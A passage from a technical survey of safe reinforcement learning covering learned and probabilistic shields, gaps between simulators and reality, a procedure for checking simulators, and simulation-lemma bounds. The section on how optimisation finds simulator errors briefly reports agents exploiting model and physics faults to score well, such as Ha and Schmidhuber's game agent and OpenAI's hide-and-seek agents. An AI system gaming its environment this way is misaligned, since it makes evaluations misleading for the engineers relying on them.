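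He and colleagues list ten runs of six steps and a threshold of 0.15 for one of their tasks, so the shield overrides an action if at least two of the ten runs are unsafe. Because ten runs is a small sample, an action with a 30% chance of a violation in the world model will produce at most one unsafe run, and so get through, about 15% of the time.

Errors in the model matter more, because more samples cannot correct them. He et al. write that the shield's safety in the true environment "relies on the fidelity with which the true dynamics are captured". Training the policy in the same world model that the shield uses strengthens this dependence. When training exploits an error in the model, the shield makes the same error and lets the action through, so only a real violation will correct the model.

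### Why the shield starts late

A learned shield is least reliable at the start of training, when the classifier's labels are arbitrary. If the classifier labeled every state unsafe, every action would fail the check and the agent would act at random. He et al. also replace the reward with a penalty whenever the shield interferes, so the agent would receive the same penalty for every action. It would explore little and collect few of the examples that could correct the labels.

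He and colleagues therefore keep the shield off until the classifier's error stops falling. In their grid world, the agent completed ten episodes of 500 steps without it. The shield then ran in every third episode at first, in every other episode from the twentieth, and in every episode from the thirtieth. Over the first 100 episodes, agents with this schedule consistently collected more reward than agents whose shield ran from the start. That comparison doesn't include violations, so it doesn't show how much harm the delay caused.

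The delay leaves the agent unprotected when it knows least about its environment. He et al. accept this as necessary unless the agent can first train elsewhere, because the classifier can learn to recognize violations only from examples of them. A shield with a correct hand-written model protects the agent from the first step onward.

### Results with a learned and a true simulator

He and colleagues compared latent shielding with an unshielded Dreamer agent and with one whose bounded prescience shield used the true simulator. In the grid world, the agent sees an image of the grid and moves to target squares while avoiding red ones, in a layout that either stays fixed or changes. In the cliff task, a car earns more reward the closer it gets to the edge, and going over is a violation. At each step, the controls stick with probability 0.1 or 0.5, making the car repeat its previous action. The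 table gives the total number of violations during training, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Latent shield | No shield | Shield with true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed layout | 1,262 | 2,306 | 0 |
| Grid, changing layouts | 14,018 | 15,309 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 58.2 | 90.0 | 24.0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 91.8 | 157.6 | 80.4 |

During training, the latent shield cut violations by 45% in the fixed grid and by 42% in the harder cliff task. In grids with changing layouts it cut them by only 8%, which is less than the variation between runs. In tests after training, the same shield reduced violations in the changing grids from 33.7 per episode to 4.5. The shield was much more useful after training, but safe exploration needs protection while the agent is still learning.

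The true simulator prevented every violation in the grid because each move has only one possible outcome and the agent can always stand still, so looking one step ahead is enough. But the agent with this shield collected less reward than the unshielded one, and the gap was wide when layouts changed (1,938 against 6,825). He et al. also found that the shielded agent's world model predicted future images less well. They suggest that the model had trouble representing unsafe states because the agent never entered any.

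In the cliff task, 80.4 violations remained even with the true simulator. He and colleagues don't explain why, but several features of the set-up probably contributed.

- **Finite look-ahead.** A prediction may end before the car reaches the edge, even if the car is already going too fast to stop.
- **Sampling.** The shield tried 1,024 runs per step, which is exactly the number of five-step sequences of four actions. If that is how the researchers chose the number, the shield ran each sequence only once, with one random draw of when the controls stick. Since one safe continuation is enough for an action to pass, a lucky draw could make a dangerous action look safe.
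- **Coarse actions.** The car accepts any acceleration from −1 to 1, but the shield rounded each command to −1, −0.1, 0.1 or 1. A command of 0.5 became 0.1. If the car then carried out the original command, it accelerated five times as hard as the shield had predicted.

Even with an exact model, the agent wasn't safe, because the shield's calculation was approximate and the task itself carried some risk. A moving car can't stop if its brakes don't respond, however accurate the calculation. The controls fail five times in a row on one occasion in 32 when the sticking probability is 0.5, and on one in 100,000 when it is 0.1.

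### Looking further ahead with safety critics

The latent shield looked two steps ahead in the grid and six in the cliff task. A longer look-ahead would compound the errors of the world model, as a later section calculates. Goodall and Belardinelli addressed this limit with safety critics, neural networks that estimate the total future cost from a state if the agent continues with its current policy. After the robot has ridden the belt into the acid a few times, the critic assigns a high cost to the belt, so the shield can detect the danger at the first cell without simulating the whole ride.

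In their Atari experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli simulated 15 steps and used the critics to extend the look-ahead to 30, or about two seconds of play. A violation costs a fixed amount *C*, and each step of delay multiplies its weight by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. A run counts as safe over *T* steps if its discounted cost, including the critic's estimate for the last simulated state, satisfies

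$$\text{cost} < \gamma^{\,T-1}\, C$$

If the costs are exact, this test is correct, because a violation at step *T* or earlier would cost at least the limit on the right-hand side. But a critic estimates the average cost over possible futures. With the paper's values of γ = 0.999 and *T* = 30, the limit is about 0.97*C*. If a run ends in a state from which a violation follows almost immediately with 90% probability, an accurate critic estimates the cost there at about 0.9*C*, so the run counts as safe. The test is therefore reliable only where the events after the simulated steps are nearly certain. The shield also uses the lower of two critics' estimates, which avoids needless overrides but makes it less cautious.

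A proposed action passes only if at least 99% of 512 simulated runs count as safe. The requirement itself is 90%, and the difference allows for error in the estimate. If the action fails, a backup policy takes over. This policy is trained in the world model alongside the main policy, but only to minimise cost. Goodall and Belardinelli found they could leave the shield on from the start of training, perhaps because a learned backup is more useful than a random action.

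Their shield reduced violations from 11,726 to 8,579 in Assault, a shooting game, and from 15,697 to 4,889 in Seaquest, a submarine game. In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) then tested a version with a newer Dreamer model on five games. The reductions ranged from 21% in the racing game Enduro to 97% in KungFuMaster, where violations fell from 427,476 to 10,936. In Enduro, two agents with no world model or shield had fewer violations than the shielded one. Both papers report a single training run per agent in each game, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

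The second paper also proves a bound on the shield's estimate. The bound requires the one-step error to be small in every state, a condition that Goodall and Belardinelli call quite strong. They add that there are few guarantees early in training, because the agent learns every component from scratch.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, applied the method to simulated robots and found another problem. A policy that learns only from reward keeps proposing the shortest route through a hazard, and the shield keeps stopping it. The two work against each other, and the results vary widely from episode to episode. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore added a penalty for predicted cost to the policy's training, so that it learns to avoid the hazard.

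With the simplest penalty, the shielded agents had 43% to 63% fewer violations than a Dreamer agent that used only an adjustable penalty on cost. In the easiest task, the shielded agents averaged 9,354 violations after a million steps and the Dreamer agent averaged 24,996, over five runs. The shielded agents collected less reward in all three tasks. The version with the simplest penalty became unstable over ten million steps, while two more elaborate penalties kept training steadier.

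These experiments date from 2021 to 2024, and a better world model should reduce the number of violations. Thousands of violations are harmless in a game or simulation, but even the best of these results would be unacceptable on a real machine.

### A strict limit and the knowledge it requires

Other researchers kept the known model and asked how strict a guarantee a shield could give when some risk is unavoidable. This is difficult because small risks add up. In one example from Heck and colleagues, an agent makes two choices, one after the other, and must keep its probability of failure at or below 20%. That probability is 10% if both choices are careful, 19% if one is risky, and 27.1% if both are.

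A common type of probabilistic shield compares each action with the safest one available and allows it if its risk is at most, say, twice as high. In this example, the shield allows both risky choices, because 19% is less than twice 10%. It doesn't take the earlier choice into account, so the agent exceeds its limit. Heck and colleagues conclude that such shields do not guarantee safety.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by giving the agent a risk budget *q*. The budget starts at the permitted probability of a violation. With each action *a*, the agent also assigns a budget to every state that could come next, under two conditions:

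$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, q(s') \le q(s), \qquad q(s') \ge \beta(s')$$

Here β(*s*′) is an upper bound on the lowest violation probability that any policy could achieve from *s*′. It equals 1 if *s*′ is already unsafe.

In the example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.20. A risky first choice fails immediately with probability 0.10, so the budget *b* for the remaining 90% of cases must satisfy 0.10 + 0.9*b* ≤ 0.20, which makes *b* at most about 0.11. The shield then blocks a second risky choice, which would need a budget of 0.19, but allows the careful choice, which needs 0.10. If the agent is careful the first time, it keeps the full 0.20 and may take the risk later.

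Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that every policy that chooses its actions based on the current state and the remaining budget meets the limit during and after training. Any learning algorithm can then search for the policy with the highest reward.

The budget also avoids a limitation that Heck and colleagues proved for ordinary shields, which observe only the path the agent takes. Suppose the wind blows a drone to the east or west side of a building with equal odds, a shortcut on each side always ends in a crash, and the crash probability must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the shortcut on only one side is safe, but a policy that takes it on both always crashes. When the drone is on the east side, the shield has no information about what the drone would have done on the west. If the shield blocks the shortcut, it may interfere with a safe policy, and if it allows the shortcut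 on both sides, it may allow a certain crash. So no shield of this kind can guarantee safety without interfering with some safe policies. The budget method avoids the problem by making the agent divide its risk between the two sides before the wind blows.

Heck and colleagues offer alternatives that don't require this commitment. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about every path the agent didn't take. It is safe, but in their experiments it allowed the same actions as a classical shield. They also built a shield that starts with only the safest actions and, after each episode, permits more if a calculation in the model shows that the limit still holds. This shield may update only between episodes, because updating during one can allow an unsafe policy.

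All these guarantees assume that the model's probabilities are correct. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues need to know every transition probability that bears on safety, which they call a strong assumption. They don't need to model the rest of the environment, so their safety model for Pacman leaves out the coins, though it still has more than 100,000 states. If the probabilities are unknown, the agent has to gather data to calculate β, and violations can occur meanwhile unless it already has a safe policy for collecting the data.

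Across six simulated tasks, with limits between 0.1% and 5%, the shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout training. The shield's model matched the environment in all six, so these results don't show what would happen if the model were wrong. In the two-choice example, the shield allows one risky choice because the total comes to 19%. If each hazard actually has a probability of 13% instead of 10%, the same choices fail 24.3% of the time, but the budget calculation would still come to 19%.

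*ProSh* (2025) applies the risk budget without a model of the environment. It relies on a learned critic that estimates how safe the backup policy is, so its guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. The theory covers only deterministic environments, which excludes sticking controls and gusts of wind. The paper proposes a safety margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy, intended to keep the agent safe early in training as well, but leaves this to future work.

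## Finding where a simulator departs from the real environment

If a shield's model estimates the probability of a hazard at 10% when it is really 13%, the error can't be found from the shield's own calculation, only by comparing the model with the real environment. Someone who knows how simulators usually go wrong can plan this comparison more easily, because different faults need different tests.

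Many of the documented cases come from two studies of the Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale electric car with a matching simulator. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) tested neural networks that keep the car on an 11-metre indoor track. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) added obstacles, a depth sensor and a motion-capture system that locates the car to within a millimetre.

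### Errors in how things move

The simplest fault is a wrong number in a correct equation, such as a friction coefficient that is too high. To look for such faults, Lambertenghi and colleagues recorded a real car's commands and replayed them in the simulator with the same timing. In left turns, the real car drove a circle with an average radius of 1.79 metres, and the simulated car's radius was 0.81 metres smaller. In right turns, the simulated radius was only 0.16 metres too small. The researchers suspect that the simulator was calibrated on right turns.

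A safety claim based on this simulator would understate how wide the car swings on a left-hand bend, and a test on right-hand bends would miss most of the error. How much the error matters depends on the policy. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the car's planner the exact positions of the obstacles, the real and simulated cars both finished all eight runs, and their paths differed by only about 0.25 metres. A planner that keeps correcting its course can compensate for a moderate steering error, at least until it needs the full steering angle.

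Engineers can use an interval to account for an error in a parameter, as He and Parker do, but only if the model includes that parameter. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) examines what happens when the model omits a variable. Its example is a drone, which has to tilt to move sideways. The policy trains in a simplified model that leaves out the tilt and moves the drone as if it had already reached whatever tilt the policy requests. A real drone needs time to tilt, so it brakes later than the model predicts and may hit a wall that it always avoided in training.

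On the full drone, a separate controller tries to produce the tilt that the policy requests. Rabiei and colleagues prove that the probability of staying safe for the whole run is then at least

$$1 - \delta - \frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0 + \beta D)$$

Here δ is the risk allowed in the simplified model, *e*₀ is the initial tilt error, and α is the share of the error that remains after each step. *D* is the total change in the requested tilt over the run, and β is the share of each change that becomes new error. *L* measures how strongly a tilt error alters the probabilities for the drone's next position. With δ = 0.05, *L* = 0.1, α = β = 0.5, *e*₀ = 0.05 and *D* = 0.2, the guaranteed probability of staying safe falls from 95% to 92%. For a jerkier policy with *D* = 2, it falls to 74%, although that policy was just as safe in the simplified model.

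The bound assumes that the simplified model is exact whenever the tilt matches the request. It also assumes that the drone's position doesn't affect how it tilts, but turbulence near a wall could make this false.

No bound covers a variable or an event that nobody thought of. The simulator gives such an event a probability of zero, so running more simulations will not reveal it. Engineers can look for missing variables by repeating the same command in the same situation and checking whether the outcome varies with something the simulator ignores, such as the time since the last charge. They can look for missing events by checking whether the simulator could have produced each entry in the incident and repair records. A single real event that it could not have produced shows that this part of the model is wrong.

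Stocco and colleagues found that their real car drove worse when its battery fell below 11.8 volts, from 12.7 when full, so they recharged it. This kept the comparison fair, but their results describe only a car with a well-charged battery.

A simulator that has passed every test can still become wrong later because the real system changes over time, as a battery does. Stocco and colleagues compared the car's first 25 laps with the next 25 and found no statistically detectable difference. But 50 laps at the car's top speed take less than seven minutes, while tyres wear and floors get polished over months. To detect such slow changes, engineers would have to repeat a fixed set of manoeuvres at intervals and compare the results. Without these repeats, a safety claim holds only for the conditions on the day of the test.

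Delays are easy to leave out of a simulator because it can compute the next state as soon as it receives a command. Stocco and colleagues found that the real car took sharper angles and corrected its steering more often than the simulated one. They suggest that one cause is the lag between the network's output and the mechanical parts' response, though they didn't test it separately. At 1.4 metres per second, the car travels 14 centimetres during a lag of a tenth of a second, on a track 52 centimetres wide.

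The software that connects a simulator to the system under test can also introduce delay. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg and colleagues connected a pedestrian detector to two commercial driving simulators. One of the links lost a fifth of its messages, so the detector sometimes waited 80 milliseconds for new data instead of 40. A car at 20 metres per second covers 1.6 metres in 80 milliseconds, and the study counted any approach within 1 metre as a near miss.

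Engineers can measure a delay by commanding a sudden change and timing the response. They can then add the delay to the simulator and repeat the safety calculation. If they leave it out, the simulated stopping distances are too short, and the error grows with speed.

### Rare events and other agents

Borg and colleagues ran each scenario in that simulator 20 times and used the most common result to remove the effect of the lost messages. This is sensible for a communication fault, but it would also discard a real danger that appears in one run out of 20.

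Learned models can lose rare events in a similar way. Suppose a gust pushes a drone 2 metres sideways in one step out of a hundred, and the air is otherwise still. A model that makes a single prediction and is trained to minimise squared error will predict a push of 2 centimetres at every step. This average is correct, but the model never predicts the gust that could blow the drone into a wall. A model that predicts a whole distribution can represent the gust if the training data contain one. The data may lack dangerous events if a shield kept the agent away from them, as in one experiment by He and colleagues.

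A test for this fault has to compare how often large deviations occur, because average error hides them. It also needs many runs, because if *n* real runs contain no violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation probability is still about 3/*n*. For example, 300 clean runs are compatible with a risk of 1%.

Errors in simulating other people and machines can make a policy look safer or more dangerous than it is. Borg's study defines each scenario by the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates. None of these describes how the pedestrian reacts to the car, but a real pedestrian may stop, jump back or start to run. Simulators that replay recorded traffic have the same problem, because the recorded cars don't react when the simulated car brakes. A safety claim from such a simulator covers only policies that act much like the one that was driving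 during the recording.

In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the freezing robot problem. A planner that ignores people's readiness to make way judges every path through a dense crowd unsafe, so the robot stops. A simulated driver who always yields causes the opposite error and makes an aggressive merge look safe. Engineers can test for either error by running two different policies in the same real situation and checking whether the people around the robot or car behave differently. If they do, a model that treats their behavior as fixed is wrong.

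### Errors in sensing and labelling

Lambertenghi and colleagues tested two driving systems. One is a neural network, trained on real images, that turns camera images directly into driving commands. The other locates obstacles with a depth sensor and plans a path around them. Each system drove in four set-ups: a fully real one, a fully simulated one, one in which a real car received only simulated sensor data, and a mixed-reality one in which software added virtual obstacles to the data from a real car's sensors. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or off the road.

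| System and scenario | Real | Simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacle on a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor system, obstacle on a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-sensor system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

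The simulator was too pessimistic about the camera network in one scenario and too optimistic in another. It was also too optimistic about the depth-sensor system. When the experimenters bypassed the sensor and gave the planner the true obstacle positions, all four real failures disappeared. The planner had been sound, but the simulated depth data had been too clean to reveal the sensor's faults. A safety claim based on that simulator therefore covers the planner but not the car's depth sensor.

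The samples are small. If the depth-sensor system had the same failure rate in simulation and in reality, a split as uneven as four failures to none would still occur roughly one time in thirteen. The camera network's split of five to none is harder to attribute to chance.

A simulator also records exactly when a violation occurs, while in the real environment a person or a program has to judge. Stocco and colleagues couldn't measure the real car's position on the track directly, so they trained a network to estimate it from the camera images. They checked the estimates on 6,638 images taken at known positions and found an average error of 2.3 centimetres. Anyone who trains a classifier to recognise violations needs this kind of check. Violations sometimes have to be judged inside a simulator too. *RoboWorld* (2026) runs robot policies in a world model that generates images, and the language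 model GPT-4o scores the results, so a spill or collision that GPT-4o misses would not lower a policy's score.

### How optimisation finds a simulator's errors

Agents tend to learn to exploit faults like these during training, and researchers have documented several cases. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing. When trained in the least random version of the model, it survived there for an average of 2,086 steps but lasted 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random. Adding randomness to the model made its errors harder to exploit, and an agent trained in that version lasted about 1,100 steps in the real game.

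Physics engines have similar loopholes. In a 2019 OpenAI experiment, agents playing hide-and-seek learned to use faults in the contact physics to push ramps out of the playing area, where their opponents couldn't reach them.

Choosing among finished policies, like training, favours those that the simulator makes look safer than they are. Suppose a team has 1,000 policies, and each violates the safety requirement in 35% of real runs, above the limit of 30%. The simulator's estimate for each policy has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A policy passes if its estimate is below 30%, which requires an error of at least 2.5 standard deviations in its favour. This happens to 0.62% of policies, so about six of the thousand pass. Their estimates average 29.4%, and the team cannot use the simulator to distinguish them from policies whose true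 violation rate is that low.

If the team had tested only one such policy, the simulator would have had about a 1 in 160 chance of passing it. More simulated runs don't help, because the error is in the simulator, not the sampling. A second simulator helps if its errors are independent of the first one's, since the chance that it also passes any of the six is then about 4%. But two simulators built from the same measurements may share errors, so both could pass all six.

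The team could also require a lower estimated risk before accepting a policy. Suppose the true risk of every policy is just above 30%, and the team wants at most a 1% chance of accepting any of them. It must then require an estimate below about 25% if it tests one policy, and below about 21.5% if it tests a thousand. Readers of a simulated safety result therefore need to know how many policies the team tested.

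*Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) notes that even small differences between a simulator and reality can make it hard to improve a robot by raising its simulated score. It therefore tests each task in many automatically generated scenes, which makes it harder for a policy to overfit to any one scene. This would not correct an error in the physics that all the scenes share.

### Measured differences between simulated and real tests

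Stocco and colleagues measured how often a simulator and the real world give the same test result. They trained three published designs for lane-keeping networks twice each, once on simulated images and once on real ones. All six networks drove 50 laps in their own environment without leaving the track. They then disturbed the camera images during driving, with noise, blur, simulated weather and changes in brightness or resolution, or with patterns calculated to mislead the network. They ran each of the 321 resulting tests in both environments.

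Each run's severity score combined the kind of failure with how early on the track it occurred. The real and simulated cars' scores matched in 185 of the 321 tests (58%). With ordinary disturbances, the real car did worse than the simulated one in 76 tests and better in 44. Agreement depended on the disturbance. Changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation drove the real cars off the track permanently in 36 of 45 tests and the simulated cars in 21. Reduced image resolution did so in 8 tests with the real cars and 6 with the simulated cars.

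The most important cases for safety are those in which the simulated car succeeded. The real car left the track in 25 of these 86 cases (29%), and in 21 of the 25 it didn't recover.

The calculated patterns had the opposite result. They caused 32 failures in 36 simulated tests but 22 in the real ones, and the real car never did worse than the simulated one. Stocco and colleagues explain that simulated images are clean and predictable, so a calculated pattern works better on them. They conclude that, at least for these networks, engineers can test this kind of attack in simulation alone, which errs on the cautious side.

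All these figures reflect differences between the two training sets as well as the simulator's errors, because each network had learned in the environment where it drove. The experiment also used one track and one small car.

Borg and colleagues compared two simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, without testing a real car. In each simulator, a search algorithm looked for dangerous encounters between a car and a pedestrian and produced 400 scenarios. All of them ended in a collision or a near miss, and the researchers called a scenario unsafe if the detector also failed to detect the pedestrian. The totals were almost the same, with 229 unsafe scenarios in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC.

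But the results often differed when the researchers ran each scenario in the other simulator. Of PreScan's 229 unsafe scenarios, only 78 were unsafe in Pro-SiVIC. In 106 of the others, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other, and in 45 the detector noticed the pedestrian. Of Pro-SiVIC's 236 unsafe scenarios, 212 were also unsafe in PreScan. In both simulators, the detector always failed when the car drove at 20 metres per second or faster.

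The search may explain part of the disagreement. It looked for the most dangerous scenarios in one simulator, so it would have favoured scenarios that looked dangerous partly because of that simulator's errors, just as selecting for safe policies favours those that look safe by mistake. The study can't show which simulator is closer to reality, but it does show that equal failure rates are weak evidence that two simulators agree. Engineers checking whether a simulator is faithful therefore have to compare results scenario by scenario.

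In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) used disagreement between simulators to improve failure prediction. They ran a lane-keeping network in two general-purpose simulators and prioritized the failures that occurred in both. This combination predicted failures better than either simulator alone. However, the predicted failures occurred on a digital twin, not a physical car, so the result is evidence about agreement between simulators.

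Research on robot arms since 2025 has mostly tested whether a simulator can rank policies. *DREAM* (2026) compared three kinds of policy on two tasks, with objects placed in matching positions in the real setup and in a simulated reconstruction. The reconstruction ranked the policies correctly in both tasks, but success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points lower in simulation than on the real robot. *WorldComposer* (2026) found a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success rates for four kinds of policy on three tasks.

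Learned simulators also matched real-world results well. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations on four tasks, but the 20 starting positions for each task came from the simulator's training distribution, so the result doesn't show how well the simulator works in unfamiliar situations. *RoboWorld* closely reproduced the ranking of eight policies on a leaderboard of real-world tests, and the agreement improved with more trials.

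Other results come from few real runs. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) had robots pack toys, route ropes and push blocks. Simulated and real success rates rose and fell together during training but sometimes differed, and each rate came from only 16 to 27 episodes. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared its simulator with reality on a single task, where two policies succeeded in both and one failed in both.

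### Which measures of realism predicted agreement

These robot studies usually report two measures. The Pearson correlation shows how closely simulated and real scores follow a straight line. The other, mean maximum rank violation, looks for pairs of policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. *SimFoundry* (2026) defines it as follows: for each policy, take the largest real difference in score between it and any policy with which it has swapped places, then average over all policies. With real scores *x* and simulated scores *y*, this is

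$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{j}\;|x_i - x_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(y_i<y_j)\neq(x_i<x_j)\big]$$

Suppose three policies succeed in 90%, 60% and 50% of real runs, and the simulator ranks the third above the second. The second and third policies each contribute 0.1, the difference between their real success rates, and the first contributes 0, so the average is 0.067.

Neither correlation nor rank violation shows whether a simulator correctly identifies which policies meet a safety limit. Suppose three policies have real violation rates of 2%, 6% and 10%, and the simulator estimates 1%, 3% and 5%. The correlation is 1 and the rank violation is 0. But with a limit of 4%, the simulator accepts the second policy, whose real rate is 6%. The simulator in *DREAM* ranked policies perfectly but underestimated their absolute performance, which is the safer direction of error. Most of these studies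 also measure task success, and a robot can hit something on the way and still complete its task.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports that Pearson correlation is unstable when policies have similar real success rates. It recommends checking a simulator with paired simulated and real runs instead of judging it by how realistic it looks.

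Evidence from driving supports doubts about judging a simulator by its appearance. In *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) used neural networks to make simulated driving images look real, then tested whether better scores on 13 standard image-quality measures went with smaller errors in a vehicle detector and a lane-keeping network. Measures that compare single images never correlated with those errors by more than about 0.45, and for several the correlation changed sign between tasks. Higher structural similarity, a common measure, went with smaller steering errors on some sets of lane images but larger errors on some sets of vehicle images.

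Measures that compare whole collections of images did better, but those that worked for one task often failed for the other. The most consistent measure compared only the part of the image relevant to each task, the vehicles for the detector and the road for the lane-keeper. Its correlation with prediction error ranged from 0.15 to 0.57 and always had the right sign. However, these tests used separate images, not a moving car.

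Lambertenghi and colleagues removed almost all the error in motion by driving a real car on simulated sensor data, but the camera network still failed five times out of five in a scenario that it completed every time in reality. In Stocco's study, the distributions of steering angles in simulation and reality were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' positions on the track differed significantly. Comparing only the network's outputs would have made the simulator look accurate.

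Borg and colleagues found a similar difference among their test measures. The pedestrian's distance from the warning area in front of the car agreed well across simulators, and the pedestrian's distance from the car agreed in most cases. The estimated time to collision depended on the simulated sensors and differed by more than 3.5 seconds in 30% to 49% of scenarios. They recommend measures that depend as little as possible on a simulator's internal sensor models.

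The network's own uncertainty partly predicted the hidden failures. Stocco and colleagues estimated it by switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much its steering varied. They considered repeating on the real car only the simulated successes with above-median uncertainty, which would have halved the real tests and caught 21 of the 25 hidden failures. In all four that it missed, the car left the track for good, so uncertainty can help decide which tests to run first but is a poor reason to skip the others.

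### A procedure for checking a simulator

These results suggest an order of work for engineers who want to know whether a simulator is faithful to a particular safety question.

1. Write down the safety constraint, the horizon, the policies and the conditions in which they will run. Decide what will count as disagreement before making any real runs.
2. Replay recorded commands. Start the simulator from a measured real state, send it the commands that the real system received, with the original timing, and compare the motion. Include left and right turns, several speeds, hard braking, and full and nearly empty batteries. Repeat each real manoeuvre at least five times to learn how much reality itself varies. Restart the simulator from the measured state every few steps, because small errors add up over a long replay and hide their source.
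3. Test the sensors separately. Give the policy real and simulated sensor data from the same positions and compare its actions. Then run it with the true positions of all objects. If failures disappear, the fault lies in the sensing.
4. Run the complete policies in both environments from matched starting points. Include the policies that scored best in simulation, since selection favours errors there, and some clumsy policies like those that an agent runs early in training.
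5. Choose the states to test. Some should be states that the policies visit often. Others should lie close to hazards, where the simulator's estimate is just inside the limit, where two simulators disagree, or where the network is uncertain. Add a random sample of simulated successes, because only a random sample shows how often the simulator misses a failure.
6. Use harmless substitutes near hazards, such as foam obstacles, low speeds or mixed reality. Substitutes need checks of their own. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that virtual obstacles lined up well with real ones nearby but poorly at 1.6 metres when there were two of them.

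Three findings should count as disagreement between the simulator and the real environment. The first is any real event to which the simulator assigns zero probability, even if it happens only once. The second is a matched test that is safe in the simulator but unsafe in reality. The reverse case also shows an error, but it is less urgent because it leads to excessive caution. The third is a violation rate that would be implausible if the simulator's estimate were correct. For example, if the simulator estimates a 1% risk of violation per run and two of the first twenty real runs end in a violation, the engineers should reject the estimate, because the chance of at least two violations would be under 2% if it were correct.

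A lack of disagreement is informative only if there were enough runs. A policy needs 59 real runs without a violation to support, with 95% confidence, a violation rate below 5%, and 299 to support a rate below 1%. Telling a true rate of 35% from a limit of 30% takes about 530 runs for a test that catches the unsafe policy 80% of the time and wrongly rejects a policy exactly at the limit 5% of the time.

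If the check reveals an error, the engineers can correct the simulator, but they need new real runs to test the correction. The runs they used for tuning will match the simulator whether or not it has become more accurate elsewhere.

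## Calculating how much simulator error a safety claim can bear

No check can show that a simulator is exact, so engineers need to know how far its remaining errors could shift the probability of a violation. The simulation lemma bounds the error over a whole run in terms of the error in a single step. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced it to analyze agents that explore an unknown environment. That version concerns expected reward, but the same reasoning applies to the probability of a violation.

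### From one step to a whole run

The one-step error *e* is 1 minus the overlap between the simulator's probabilities for the next state and the real ones. The overlap is the sum, over all possible next states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. If the simulator gives the delivery drone a 0.95 chance of reaching the right cell and a 0.05 chance of drifting into a building, and the real chances are 0.90 and 0.10, the overlap is 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95 and *e* is 0.05.

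Now imagine the same policy running in the simulator and in reality, side by side and from the same state. Wherever the probabilities overlap, let one random draw decide both outcomes. At each step, the two runs then move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − *e*. After *H* steps they are still identical with probability at least (1 − *e*)^*H*. If the runs are identical, a violation happens in both or in neither, so only runs that have separated can make the two probabilities differ. Therefore

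$$\big|\Pr_{\text{real}}[\text{violation within } H] - \Pr_{\text{sim}}[\text{violation within } H]\big| \;\le\; 1-(1-e)^H \;\le\; He$$

The second inequality holds because the chance of at least one separation cannot exceed the sum of the chances at each step. The argument works for any event that depends only on the first *H* steps, such as reaching a charger in time. It requires the one-step error to be at most *e* in every state and for every action the policy might take there.

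Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use the overlap to tighten the lemma's bound for expected reward. They explain that the usual proofs count the same misplaced probability again at every step, so the total can exceed 1. With *e* = 0.001 and 2,000 steps, *He* is 2, which is useless as a bound because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The exact expression gives 0.86.

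The table shows the largest difference that the exact expression allows.

| One-step error | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.634 | 0.993 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.394 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.049 |
| 0.00002 | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

To use the table, engineers subtract the allowance from the safety limit. Suppose the limit is a 5% risk of violation over 500 steps. If *e* is at most 0.00002, the allowance is 1%, so a policy qualifies if its exact risk in the simulator is 4% or less. If they know only that *e* is at most 0.001, the allowance is 39%, and even a simulated risk of zero would not establish the claim.

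Shields with learned models predict only a short way ahead because the possible error grows with each step. With a one-step error of 0.01, a six-step prediction can be wrong by 0.06 and a thirty-step prediction by 0.26.

Limits on expected cost are more sensitive to the horizon, because an error early in the run can add cost at every later step. If the cost per step lies between 0 and 1 and the simulator assigns it correctly, the finite-horizon version of Lobel and Parr's bound allows the expected total to differ by

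$$H - \frac{1-(1-e)^H}{e}$$

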